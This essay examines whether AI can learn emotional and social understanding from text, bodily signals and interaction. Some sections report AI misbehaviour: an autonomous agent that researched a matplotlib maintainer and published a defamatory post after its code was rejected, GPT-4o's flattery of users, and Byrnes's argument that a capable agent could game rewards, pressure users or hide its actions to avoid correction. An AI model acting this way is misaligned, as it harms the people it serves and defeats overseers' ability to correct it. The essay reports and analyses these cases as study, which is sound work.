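Other experiments examine whether models behave in ways we might call vindictive. Elif Akata and colleagues had language models play the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect, but in any single round a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. Over repeated rounds, each player can punish the other for defecting. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-4 never cooperated again after the other agent defected once, even though that agent cooperated in every later round.

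This is unforgiving, but it isn't necessarily vindictive. Suppose mutual cooperation earns each player 8 points a round, and defecting against a cooperator earns 10. If nine rounds are left and the other player is certain to cooperate in all of them, returning to cooperation earns 72 points and defecting earns 90. A player who wanted only points would therefore defect without bearing a grudge. The researchers acknowledge this difficulty. They also found that GPT-4 became more forgiving when told that the other player sometimes made mistakes. But a vindictive person might also relent on learning that an injury was accidental, so we can't tell from this which motive GPT-4's behaviour resembles more.

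An unforgiving record is also not typical of language models. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 in the repeated game and found that all three tended to cooperate more than people do.

A better test for vindictiveness would require players to give something up to retaliate, with no benefit to themselves, as with Joan's secret deletion. After the last round, for example, each player could give up one point to take three from the other, who would never find out. A player motivated only by greed or deterrence would keep the point. A model that regularly gave it up, but only after the other player had defected, would be behaving vindictively.

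Even that would not show that the model had the concept. A two-line program can cooperate until its opponent defects and then defect forever, without having any concept of revenge. Conversely, a novelist can understand vindictiveness thoroughly and still be a forgiving person.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent did something outside the laboratory that looked slanderous and vindictive. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people give a language model a personality and leave it to act on the internet by itself. It submitted a change to the code of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. According to Willison (2026), the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written, which accused Shambaugh of prejudice.

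In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes how the agent searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and the internet for personal information about him. In its post, the agent claimed that he had rejected the code because he was insecure, feared that AI would make him worthless and wanted to protect "his little fiefdom". It ignored the context of his decision and presented invented details as fact.

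Shambaugh calls the post defamatory, and it has most of the elements of defamation. The agent published it publicly, and it was damaging, since about a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw across the internet took the agent's side. Whether it was false is more complicated. Shambaugh did reject the code because an AI agent submitted it. The project required a human who understood each contribution, and the maintainers had set this task aside as practice for new programmers. But the agent had no good evidence for the motive it attributed to him.

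The agent made the mistake illustrated by the calculation about Joan. A maintainer who felt threatened by AI would probably have rejected the code, but so would one who was following the rules, so the rejection was almost no evidence of his motive. The agent used words such as "prejudice" and "gatekeeping" fluently and built an emotionally effective case around them, but the evidence didn't support applying them to him.

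It is also unclear who was at fault. The person who ran the agent later came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator denied ordering the post or reading it beforehand, and described giving the agent very little guidance beyond short messages such as "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions not to stand down if it was right and not to be an asshole.

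Shambaugh thinks there is a 75% chance that the agent attacked him without being instructed to, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote the post or prompted it by hand in a chat session. He used an activity log to show that the agent published the post eight hours into 59 hours of continuous work, which is some evidence for the first explanation. That pattern suggests a machine was running, but the operator could still have sent it a message during that time. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so the case is not evidence about any particular model.

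The agent retaliated openly, and shaming Shambaugh might have got the code accepted. Open retaliation that serves a purpose is the kind of act that reveals least about whether the agent was vindictive. It later apologised and made no other attacks, which counts against a lasting wish to harm him. The internet is full of posts by people who feel wronged and denounce someone by name. A model that had learned to write such posts, with a personality file telling it to push back, could have produced this one without anything resembling resentment. Shambaugh accepts that such agents may only be playing characters, but thinks this makes no difference to the victim, just as it doesn't matter whether a burglar is a career criminal or is only trying out crime.

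A second incident involved a falsehood but no attack. The news site Ars Technica covered the story and attributed several quotations to Shambaugh that he had never said or written. An AI tool had made them up, and a reporter had used them without checking. Although false and published, the quotations mostly expressed reasonable worries and did little to harm his reputation, so most people would call this careless misquotation rather than slander. The reporter apologised and took responsibility.

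The readers who sided with the agent are also evidence that applying these concepts correctly requires knowing the facts of the case. They knew what prejudice was, and presumably most had reputations of their own and some experience of unfair accusations, but they had heard only the agent's side. Shambaugh noticed that they generally came from links to the agent's post, and that people who had read his account or the full discussion of the code were less likely to agree with the agent.

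## What does text leave out, and would bodily signals supply it?

A system given only the emails and complaint files from Amir's office would have information about the slander and the missing client notes, but much less about the hundreds of mornings when Carla and Joan said hello and got on with their work, because nobody writes that down. People write a lot about each other, but what they write is not a fair sample of what they do and feel. Some researchers want to fill the gaps with recordings of hearts, skin, faces and brains, which people can't edit as easily as their words.

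### What people don't bother to write

Computer scientists use the term "reporting bias" for the mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) measured it in about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared more than four times as often as "hugged" and nearly four times as often as "breathed". "Was late" was fifteen times as common as "was on time". People wrote about plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although the United States had 83 plane crashes and about 101,000 motorcycle crashes in 2006.

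Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons why text leaves things out. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that speakers try to give as much information as their listeners need and no more, so they omit what everyone already knows. Speakers also prefer to talk about what interests people. Hardly anyone states some basic facts of psychology, such as that people act for reasons, including to get pleasure and avoid loss.

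Suppose one lunch in a thousand between two colleagues ends in a quarrel, and people are 200 times as likely to write about a quarrel as about an ordinary lunch. Then about one in six of the lunches people write about ended in a quarrel. A learner that assumed these lunches were typical would greatly overestimate how often colleagues quarrel, and reading about more lunches would not help, because the proportion would stay the same.

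But people reveal what is normal when they mention exceptions. Someone who writes that she crashed her car but wasn't hurt implies that crashes often hurt people. The same should work for feelings. "He didn't even apologise" implies that most people would have, and "for once, lunch was pleasant" implies that lunch was usually unpleasant.

Language models seem to use at least some of this information. Shwartz and Choi, in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that early models judged the plausibility of common but rarely mentioned events better than raw word counts would suggest. But they overestimated very rare events, exaggerating the bias already in their training text. Today's models are far more capable, and their errors about people don't always go in this direction. The digital twins, for instance, said too often that people are fair and can be trusted, which we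 would not expect if the overreporting of murder in text had skewed their answers.

### What people hide, or never notice

Joan may tell her colleagues that she is fine, because admitting she was humiliated would humiliate her further. Novels and anonymous posts reveal some of what people hide in this way, as they do with secret revenge. A model can learn from them that people in Joan's position often say they are fine when they aren't, but not whether Joan is one of them.

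Some people couldn't report their feelings accurately even if they wanted to. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) mention alexithymia, a condition in which people struggle to describe their feelings with emotion words. They add that people can be in an emotional state without being aware of it. A memoirist can't describe a feeling she never noticed, though her sister might have noticed it and written about it.

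### Whose lives, and whose emotions

Cyc, a large hand-built database of common knowledge, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because the only people from that period it had information about were famous. A language model is trained on far more than Cyc ever contained, but it too has the most information about people who wrote or were written about. As Kennington points out, many languages have no writing system. Their speakers enter the written record mostly through outsiders or in a second language.

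Languages divide up feelings differently. The anthropologist Robert Levy reported in 1973 that Tahitians had no general word for sadness. People who had suffered a loss described themselves as tired or heavy, and often thought they were ill. A model trained mostly on English could read such an account and call the person sad. That might be a good translation, or it might miss how she understands her condition, which affects whether she will look for company or medicine.

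Researchers have also relied heavily on English. Barrett and colleagues note that the six emotions that most research on faces focuses on come from modern American English. The social norms test on which models beat individual people used only American ratings. Emotion directions in language models carry over to several languages, but this may be because the languages have similar emotion concepts or because the model applies English concepts to the others.

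### How things feel, look and move

Text might also be a poor source of information about sensation and movement. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, using about 4,400 English words, such as "flower" and "justice", that thousands of people had rated in two earlier projects.

The ratings covered eighteen features. Seven were not tied to a particular sense or movement, and three of these concerned emotion: valence, arousal and dominance (a sense of control). Six measured how much people experience something through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell or interoception (sensing one's own body from within, as with hunger or a pounding heart). The other five were about movements of the legs, arms, mouth, head and torso.

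The researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. When asked how much they experienced things through their senses or movements, ChatGPT models replied that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" did. They then checked whether each model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another:

| Kind of feature | No detectable shortfall, all four models | No detectable shortfall, GPT-4 |
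|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a sense or movement | 16 of 28 comparisons | 7 of 7 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

The emotion ratings were among the models' strengths. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.93 for valence, 0.64 for arousal and 0.63 for dominance. Two different groups of people who rated the same words agreed about as closely on arousal and dominance, with their averages correlating at 0.62 and 0.69. However, GPT-4's arousal ratings correlated with the second group's at only 0.43.

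Interoception, a person's sense of her own body, is the sensory feature that matters most for emotion, since on several theories it is part of what she feels when she is afraid. GPT-3.5 and the two Google models did badly on it. GPT-3.5 agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other, by 1.84 standard deviations, and the Google models did worse. GPT-4's shortfall was only 0.11, so the paper's title describes the other three models better than it describes GPT-4.

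Xu and colleagues think GPT-4 and Gemini improved on GPT-3.5 and PaLM partly because they had trained on images, while the older models had trained only on text. The newer models improved most on features that are closely related to vision in people's ratings. This relationship accounted for 70% of the differences in improvement between features for OpenAI's models, and 26% for Google's. Some of the features that improved, such as touch, aren't visual themselves.

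This is suggestive, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways. The researchers also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4, so images may not have been necessary for much of the improvement. A photograph also can't show how a stomach feels, although learning what people can see may help a model work out what they only feel.

Movement remained the weakest area. People may rarely describe how they move their torsos, which would be another case of reporting bias, or such knowledge may depend more on having a body. The study can't show which explanation is right. Its main models are also more than two years old, and the gap had already narrowed a lot between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the results are a poor guide to how large the gap is now.

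Even perfect ratings would show only that a model had learned what people report. A model can learn that people feel heartbreak in the chest without learning what it feels like, much as people born blind can learn that bananas are yellow.

### Mumford's plan to record emotion

The mathematician David Mumford, who now argues that an AI assistant would need an apprenticeship among people, earlier proposed a more biological remedy. In *Can an artificial intelligence machine be conscious?* (2019), he wrote that programmers could already give a machine models of what other agents know and plan, but that it still lacked emotion, without which it would never really connect with people. He attributed this gap partly to researchers' failure to agree on what the emotions are. Paul Ekman listed six, Robert Plutchik eight, and Jaak Panksepp seven quite different ones, including playing and seeking.

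Mumford suggested starting from data instead. Volunteers would lie in a brain scanner with an intravenous line in one arm and listen to novels. At each moment, researchers would record the volunteer's brain activity, the bodily response (including hormones, heartbeat and facial expression), and the social situation, including what had just happened and what happened next. A computer would then look for recurring combinations, and each cluster of similar combinations would define an emotional state. He expected a flexible classification with many variants rather than one definitive list. He predicted that without this analysis, programmers would struggle to make robots respond to human emotions.

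That prediction was wrong for conversation in text. Language models learned to do well on tests of emotional intelligence without such recordings, and people rated an AI fundraiser as more empathetic than professional canvassers. The recordings might still help with things people don't put into words.

The novels are a clever choice because they would easily provide a wide range of social situations. But the recordings would capture the listener's emotions, which can be very different from the characters'. When Iago lies to Othello, a listener may feel dread while Othello feels grateful to a man he believes is an honest friend. A volunteer also probably wouldn't feel slandered by listening to a story about someone else. And volunteers in a scanner have to lie still, which is a problem if the body's response depends largely on what a person is about to do, as some researchers think.

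### What heartbeats, sweat and hormones reveal

Most of the bodily signals in this debate come from the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the heart, blood vessels, breathing and sweat glands without deliberate effort. Researchers measure sweating through skin conductance, or how easily a weak electric current passes through the skin. According to *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions*, a meta-analysis of studies in which people tried to calm negative emotions, skin conductance and pupil size mainly reflect how aroused someone is. Heart rate, the startle reflex and facial muscle activity are more closely related to whether the emotion is pleasant or unpleasant.

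Hormones respond more slowly. Cortisol, which rises under stress, typically peaks twenty minutes or more after the stressful event begins, when a volunteer might already be reading the next chapter. It also rises after waking and during hard exercise.

These signals could help place someone on the two scales of core affect. But anger and fear are both unpleasant and intense, so Mumford's plan also requires a way to tell them apart. That depends on whether each emotion has its own bodily pattern.

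*Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) compared two views of how emotions appear in the body. On the first, every emotion has a bodily "fingerprint" that varies a little but is always recognisable. On the second, which Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory predicts, an emotion such as anger is a population of varied episodes. A person might be angry about an overcooked fish or a colleague's promotion. She might shout, cry, freeze or smile, and her body prepares for whichever she is about to do.

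The researchers combined 202 laboratory studies with 8,443 participants. Thirty-five combinations of an emotion (or a neutral state) and a bodily measure had enough data to interpret, and in 22 of them the measure changed reliably from its starting level. So emotions do affect the body, but they affect it in overlapping ways:

| Emotion | What rose on average |
|---|---|
| Anger | heart rate, blood pumped per minute, blood pressure, breathing rate, skin conductance |
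| Fear | heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate, skin conductance |
| Happiness | heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate, skin conductance |
| Sadness | heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate |
| Disgust | skin conductance (the only measure with enough data) |

In about half of the combinations, results for the same emotion also varied considerably between studies. Blood pressure in anger, for example, could rise, fall or stay the same. Differences in method, such as whether participants watched a film or imagined a scene, explained little of this variation.

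Siegel and colleagues also tried something close to Mumford's plan. They had a computer sort the results into four to six groups using only the bodily changes, without emotion labels. The groups' match with the emotions scored about 0.07, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means a perfect match. A second program, which had learned from labelled examples, was fairly good at spotting anger but classified other emotions as anger almost as often.

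This is strong evidence against simple fingerprints but weaker evidence against Mumford's proposal. Each item the computer sorted was an average over a group of participants, and the researchers had to estimate more than half the values because most studies had taken only a few measurements. They also note that the sorting method assumes a kind of distribution that their data didn't have. Mumford wanted to combine bodily responses with brain activity and social context, and this analysis included neither.

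### Faces and brains

People often don't make the facial expression expected for an emotion, such as a scowl for anger. Barrett and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, in which the expected expression appeared in only about 19% of emotional episodes. In one study of judo fighters who had just won a match, 8 out of 55 produced the type of smile that supposedly shows real happiness, and all eight were interacting with someone at the time.

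People also make these expressions for other reasons, and most studies don't report how often. Someone may scowl because she is concentrating or smile to be polite. Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements* describes research in which professional actors used many different faces to portray the same emotion, and similar faces to portray different emotions. Barrett and her colleagues think faces do carry meaning, but that it depends heavily on the situation.

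The search for emotions in the brain has had similar results. *Identifying Emotions on the Basis of Neural Activation* notes that more than two hundred brain-imaging papers had not found a region that was consistently active in one emotion and no other. *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* adds that the amygdala is neither necessary nor sufficient for fear, which fits S.M.'s panic when she breathed carbon dioxide. Both papers therefore look for patterns of activity spread across the brain.

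Such patterns can distinguish emotions within a study, but Barrett and colleagues say they differ from one study to the next. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization* describes a possible reason. Researchers usually start with labels such as "anger" and "fear", choose films or music that separate them as clearly as possible, and train a program to tell the resulting recordings apart. If it succeeds, it may have learned the differences between those films or pieces of music rather than between anger and fear in general. Mumford's plan partly avoids this problem because his computer would look for clusters without labels, in whatever situations the novels contained.

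### The researchers who do find patterns

Other reviews give more support to the idea that emotions have distinct bodily patterns. *Towards PPG-based anger detection for emotion regulation*, a paper on sensors that use light to measure the pulse, relies on Sylvia Kreibig's review of 134 studies. Kreibig found that in most studies of anger, the heart beat faster and more regularly, and diastolic blood pressure (the pressure between beats) rose.

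The two reviews' findings conflict less than they appear to. Siegel and colleagues also found that anger raises heart rate and diastolic blood pressure on average. Kreibig asked whether most studies of an emotion found a change in the same direction. To detect anger, a device needs a change that is not only consistent but also uncommon in other states. A faster heartbeat doesn't meet that requirement because it is just as typical of fear and of climbing stairs.

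A better reply from defenders of fingerprints is that laboratory emotions are too mild. A film clip may annoy someone without producing the full bodily response of real anger. If so, averaging hundreds of weak experiments would hide patterns that are clear in everyday life. *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* also describes an intermediate position, in which each emotion has a typical bodily pattern but individual episodes depart from it.

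Averaging could also hide brief patterns. *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* reports an experiment that looked for short-lived combinations of bodily changes while people watched clips meant to evoke five emotions. The analysis did not use information about which clip was playing, yet some combinations were more common during certain clips. But everyone saw the clips in the same order, so tiredness might have contributed. The participants were also healthy older adults, most of them white and highly educated.

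### What a sensor would add to a message

Each person may also have a fairly stable pattern of bodily responses to emotion that differs from other people's. Joan's hands might sweat when she is ashamed, while Amir's heart races. An average over both would reveal little, but a program that had studied Joan for a month might recognize her emotions well.

For this reason, an accuracy figure for a wearable sensor means little unless we know whom its makers tested it on. If they train a program on some of Joan's recordings and test it on the rest, it can use her individual pattern. It may also use irrelevant similarities between recordings from the same day, such as how tightly she wore the strap. If they test it on Carla, whose recordings weren't used in training, it can rely only on patterns that people share. The program can therefore score well on the first test and still do poorly for a new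 user.

The program also needs to learn which of Joan's recordings show shame, and usually the only way to find out is to ask her. According to Barrett and colleagues, no objective measure shows that a particular emotion is present, so researchers in general depend on what participants report or what observers infer. If Joan doesn't notice her shame, or calls it tiredness, the program will learn her mistake. Researchers who hope to use bodily signals to fill the gaps in what people say therefore still need people's reports to interpret those signals.

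A sensor can tell us little about a person's emotion if we know nothing about the situation. Suppose Carla's watch shows that her heart rate has jumped. Suppose also that anger, fear and happiness were equally likely beforehand, and that they raise heart rate in 80%, 70% and 60% of cases. The jump increases the probability of anger only from 33% to 38%. Learning that she had just heard about Joan's promotion would tell us far more, and text provides that kind of information.

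Bodily signals are more useful for judging the intensity and timing of emotion. Amir's message might not show how upset he is, or which part of the story upsets him most, and a change in skin conductance as he typed could help with both. A similar change in Joan could raise doubts about her claim that she is fine, but the system would still have to work out whether she was humiliated, furious or stressed for an unrelated reason, such as running late for a train.

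### Recording a body is not the same as having one

A record of Joan's heartbeat is indirect data, like her diary. It comes from her body, but the system receives it as a series of numbers and learns what tends to come before and after them. If the system also received brain scans and hormone levels from a million volunteers, it would learn much more about human bodies without having one. If its developers rewarded it when its users' bodies calmed down, it would learn from the effects of its actions on people, but it would still have no body of its own.

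Before the carbon dioxide experiment, S.M. could have studied recordings of other people's panic attacks and learned to predict when their breathing would speed up. But when she had a panic attack herself during the experiment, she said the sensations were completely new to her.

Having a body also changes what a signal does. When Joan walks into the meeting, her racing heart may distract her, and she may leave early to calm down. A system that monitors her watch can predict this and even suggest a walk, but to the system her heart rate is only information about her. A signal would be more like Joan's own if it came from something the system had to keep within limits to go on working, such as a robot's battery charge.

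## What does interaction teach that reading does not?

A system that only records Joan's heartbeat has to wait for something to happen to her. If it can also suggest a walk, it can find out whether walks calm her down. People learn about each other this way too, by trying something, getting corrected, living with the result and building up a history with particular people. Much of the dispute about whether AI needs a social life is over how far reading can replace this.

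### What watching cannot settle

Suppose Amir has quarrelled with Joan and wonders whether to apologise. He has watched colleagues quarrel for years. In half of the quarrels somebody apologised the next day, and 90% of those pairs made up, compared with 20% of the others. Apologising may have helped them make up, or people may apologise only when they sense that the other person has already softened and would make up anyway. If only the two people involved can sense this, both explanations predict the same pattern, and watching more quarrels would not tell Amir which is right.

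He can find out more by apologising while Joan is still plainly furious:

| How often people make up | If apologies work | If people apologise only to those who have softened |
|---|---|---|
| Quarrels he has watched, with an apology | 90% | 90% |
| Quarrels he has watched, without one | 20% | 20% |
| His apology to someone still furious | 90% | 20% |

If Amir began by thinking the two explanations equally likely and Joan makes up with him, the probability that apologies work rises to 82%. If she doesn't, it falls to 11%. Scientists call what he does an intervention, as opposed to an observation. It is informative because it breaks the usual link between apologising and sensing that the moment is right.

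A reader might still learn whether apologies work, because text is full of other people's interventions, including letters to advice columns from people who apologised too early. A novel may also report that a character was still furious, which an onlooker in the office couldn't see. But by acting, Amir can choose his own test and try it on Joan, the person he needs to know about, who may not react as most people do.

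Correction has a similar advantage, because it is about the learner's own mistakes. Harry Collins learned to talk like a physicist by talking with physicists, who could correct him. A history with one person matters because much of what sets people apart is particular to the individual, as the studies of digital twins found. But once that history exists, someone else can read it. An assistant with access to ten years of messages between Amir and Joan might know more about their friendship than a colleague who joined last month.

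Bearing the consequences of an interaction is different from learning from them. If Amir apologises badly and loses a friend, both he and a system that drafted the apology can learn from the result. But only Amir has a reason of his own to care about it, because the system has lost nothing.

### Twenty years of practice

Mumford argues that people need about twenty years to learn to act among other people, and that AI agents have had nothing comparable. At four or five, children understand that others have their own desires and feelings. They begin to remember sequences of events from their own lives, such as how a fight with a friend started, and to imagine future ones. They also begin to play cooperatively, and Mumford thinks keeping a game fun for everyone takes essentially the same understanding as working well with colleagues. The ability to make complex plans, with alternatives in case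 something goes wrong, doesn't fully develop until adolescence.

He links these stages to the growth of myelin, a coating that long nerve fibres need to work properly. The brain adds it rapidly in the first five years and again in adolescence, especially on the connections between the sensory areas and the frontal lobe, which handles planning. This weakens the comparison with AI, because some of the twenty years is spent on physical brain growth, which a machine doesn't have to wait for.

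A machine can also be copied. A thousand copies of an agent, each working in a different office for a week, would gather nearly twenty years of office experience between them. Developers would still need a way to combine what the copies had learned, and because each copy would have experienced only its first week, none would have worked with someone who remembers a mistake from the year before.

Mumford's evidence that agents lack social understanding is a handful of failures. In one experiment, Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of an office vending machine. An engineer jokingly asked it for a one-inch cube of tungsten, a very dense metal. Claude assumed that many employees wanted such cubes, ordered a supply and, according to Mumford, emptied its account when they didn't sell. He also mentions OpenClaw, the software behind the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh. He says the software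 was mostly helpful but sometimes deleted important files or answered emails in the wrong tone.

The vending machine experiment dates from 2025, so it is a poor guide to what agents can do now. Even then, the model could surely have explained what a prank was, but it had not worked out that these particular engineers were playing one. That is a well-read newcomer's mistake rather than a four-year-old's, so it supports Mumford's case for an apprenticeship. It does not support the idea that an AI first needs anything like a childhood, and agents have become useful without one.

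Mumford thinks the biggest obstacle may be finding training data. Programs learned games by playing against themselves, and robots can learn from videos of workers, but social situations are subtler. He suggests that the nearest thing to a simulation of them is a novel, which he sees as a sample of what its author believes could happen among people, but he doubts reading novels would be enough.

### Learning by watching

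Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, writes about "brain-like" AI, which nobody has yet built and which would learn by the same methods as the human brain. He suspects that it could do most of its social learning by watching people, with interaction as "the icing on the cake". He thinks watching can be active, since a child on the sidelines chooses whom to watch, tries to guess what they will do next, and can practise it alone afterwards.

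Byrnes bases this partly on David Lancy's survey of childhood across cultures, which finds that adults rarely teach children important skills directly. He thinks that educated Westerners overrate explicit instruction and feedback. But this is evidence about lessons, not about taking part. A girl whom nobody teaches to fish still gets practice and feedback when she goes out in the boat, loses the catch and hears her uncle's reaction.

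His other reason is speed. An AI that ran a thousand times faster than a brain could get through twenty years of experience in about a week. A thousand hours of live conversation would still take it six weeks, because people can't talk any faster. A company that raised its AI among people would fall behind one that used videos, which an AI can watch at any speed. That is a good reason to expect companies to prefer videos, but it isn't evidence that an AI would learn as much from them. Byrnes calls these ideas speculative. He also thinks that no upbringing, whether through videos or among people, would make an AI kind unless its designers had built in something like human social drives.

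### Practising conversation

Researchers have begun to let language models practise social interaction. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes an environment in which two agents play characters with personalities, secrets and private goals. In one task, a man is selling an antique chair for $100. The buyer wants to pay $80 and the seller wants to get $90, but neither knows the other's goal. They take turns to speak, gesture or act, for up to 20 turns. A judge, either a person or the model GPT-4, then scores each agent on seven things, including whether it achieved its goal, what happened to the relationship and whether it kept its secret. On the hardest scenarios, GPT-4 achieved its goals less well than people did, though this 2023 result may not hold for newer models.

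*SOTOPIA-π* (2024) turned the test into a training method by using scores assigned by GPT-4 to improve other models. Later work mostly uses reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher numerical reward. Because the score comes at the end of the conversation, it is not obvious which remarks raised or lowered it.

Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, had GPT-4o read each finished conversation and score how much each remark had contributed to the goal, to the relationship and to finding things out. A small model trained on these scores had an average goal score of 7.81 out of 10, compared with 6.76 for a model that had only imitated GPT-4o's conversations. When GPT-4o scored each remark without seeing what came next, training on the scores did not help, and the average was 6.69. This is some of the clearest evidence that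 the consequences of remarks carry information that the remarks alone don't, although the consequences here were a model's replies.

The improvement over a model trained by the SOTOPIA-π method was 0.97 points when GPT-4o did the scoring, but 0.48 when people did. Yu and colleagues found that the gains also held up with other models as judges and partners. Still, the gap between GPT-4o's scores and people's is what one would expect if the model had partly learned to produce what GPT-4o scores highly.

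In *SocialRL*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on whole conversations, rewarding them for building rapport at the start, pursuing the goal in the middle and ending on good terms. In one scenario, Ethan wants Benjamin to take his turns faster in a board game without spoiling the evening. Before training, the model playing Ethan agreed with everything until Benjamin himself proposed a time limit, and it scored zero for its goal. After training, it suggested a timer, accepted Benjamin's offer of ninety seconds and got full marks, without harming the friendship any more than before.

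Across four sets of scenarios, the training raised goal scores by an average of 9.2 percentage points. On the main set, about half of the gain came from the weakest of the four models, which rose from 30.5% to 52.3%. The best trained model reached 59.6%, while GPT-5.5, a much stronger model without this training, reached 69.0%. So this practice helps small models, but a model with better general abilities can outscore them without it. Wang and colleagues also report that their models still compromise too much and respond rigidly to unexpected moves.

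### The trouble with simulated partners

In all this training, the other person is a language model. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) even trains a single model by having it play every participant. This approach worked for chess, where the rules are the same whoever is playing. But in conversation, the learner is supposed to be learning about the other person. If a simulated Joan forgives Amir because the model playing her learned from text that apologies work, his apology tests what the model learned rather than how the real Joan would respond.

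Simulated people are also too easy to deal with. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people bring customer-service problems to an AI agent and compared them with 31 simulated customers. The simulated customers were more cooperative, gave all their details at once and quietly tried something else when the agent made a mistake, whereas real people complained. The agent therefore succeeded more often with simulated customers. The best simulator scored 76.0 on an index of resemblance to real customers, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better simulators. The gap may be even larger with actual customers, because the people in the study were acting out problems the researchers had given them. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User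 Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap between real people and 24 simulators of users who wanted help with coding or writing.

The best evidence on whether this matters comes from *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026). Suh, Raj and colleagues trained copies of the same small assistant with different simulated users, then had 283 people compare the results. A copy trained with a model told to play a user did no better than the untrained original, winning 51% of comparisons. A second copy, trained with a model that had learned from real users' messages to chatbots, won 58%. On a separate set of real users' tasks, the second copy's advantage over the first was largest in creative writing and negligible in mathematics and coding, where understanding the user matters less.

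A seven-point difference is modest, and the assistants were far smaller than the ones people normally use. But the result complicates the contrast between interaction and reading. Practice was useful because the partner had learned from text that recorded how people respond to an AI. The novels and forum threads in ordinary training data contain little of that. Some of what seems to require interaction may therefore be learnable from records of the right interactions.

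Someone has to collect such records, however, and they go out of date as people get used to AI. They also describe users in general. None of these experiments tested whether an agent gets better at understanding one person by interacting with her for months.

### Rewards from the user's life

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025), two pioneers of reinforcement learning, argue that AI agents should learn through interaction because imitating people can't take them beyond what people already know. They point out that an AI that had learned to reason from human writing a thousand years ago would have explained physics in religious terms, and only experiments could have corrected it. The same could apply to mistakes about people. Language models seem to have learned our habit of assuming that people are more rational than they are, and training on more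 of the same writing would not correct it.

Silver and Sutton propose agents that learn continuously over months or years and get their rewards from what happens in the world. At present, a human expert often judges an AI's advice before anyone has followed it. Under their proposal, a health assistant would learn from the user's resting heart rate, hours of sleep and activity, and a cookery assistant would learn from whether the user liked the cake. The agent would use this experience to predict the effects of its actions, such as how a user's sleep would change if it recommended a gym. A second learning process would use users' reports of how satisfied they were to adjust which signals counted toward the reward and how much.

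In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) agrees that powerful AI will probably learn this way. This alarms him because an agent can raise any of these signals in ways nobody wants. It could strap the user's step counter to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise. If the reward includes the user's satisfaction or signs of distress, it could pressure the user into giving good reports. He thinks adjusting the mixture of signals doesn't help if every available mixture rewards something terrible.

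Silver and Sutton argue that people can correct a bad reward by trial and error. In their example, an agent told to make paperclips would notice that people were getting upset, and its reward would change long before it used up the planet's resources. They concede that this doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Byrnes thinks such correction works only while the agent is too weak to interfere, because a capable enough agent would foresee the correction and plan around it, for instance by hiding what it was doing.

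The disagreement is therefore more about how a learner would use what interaction teaches than about what interaction teaches. In Byrnes's example, an observer who sees Ahmed queueing for ice cream can work out what Ahmed wants and what queueing will get him without wanting anything on Ahmed's behalf. An agent that had learned from years of someone's heartbeats and complaints could know that person extremely well and use the knowledge only to raise its own reward.

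His examples involve an agent much more powerful and ruthless than a health app, but the problem doesn't depend on that. Suppose Amir's assistant is rewarded when his pulse is calmer the next day. It could help him sort things out with Carla, which would be stressful for a week. Or it could persuade him that the slander is none of his business, and he would sleep well that night.

### Learning to flatter

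Something similar has already happened with a simpler signal. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Before the release, users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead even though some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off.

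The timing of the ratings helps explain this. If the assistant tells Amir that he is obviously right and should confront Carla in front of the team, he can click thumbs up at once, before he sees how she reacts at the meeting. Users therefore often rate advice that nobody has tried, much like the experts whose ratings Silver and Sutton want to replace. A reward that arrived after the meeting would penalize this flattery, but not praise for a poem that Amir never shows to anyone else.

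The flattery was in one respect a failure of social understanding. Many users found the praise ridiculous, and a model that understood them individually would have noticed who wanted an honest opinion. A model can praise everyone knowing only that people on average like to hear that they are right, and language models are much better at understanding people on average than as individuals.

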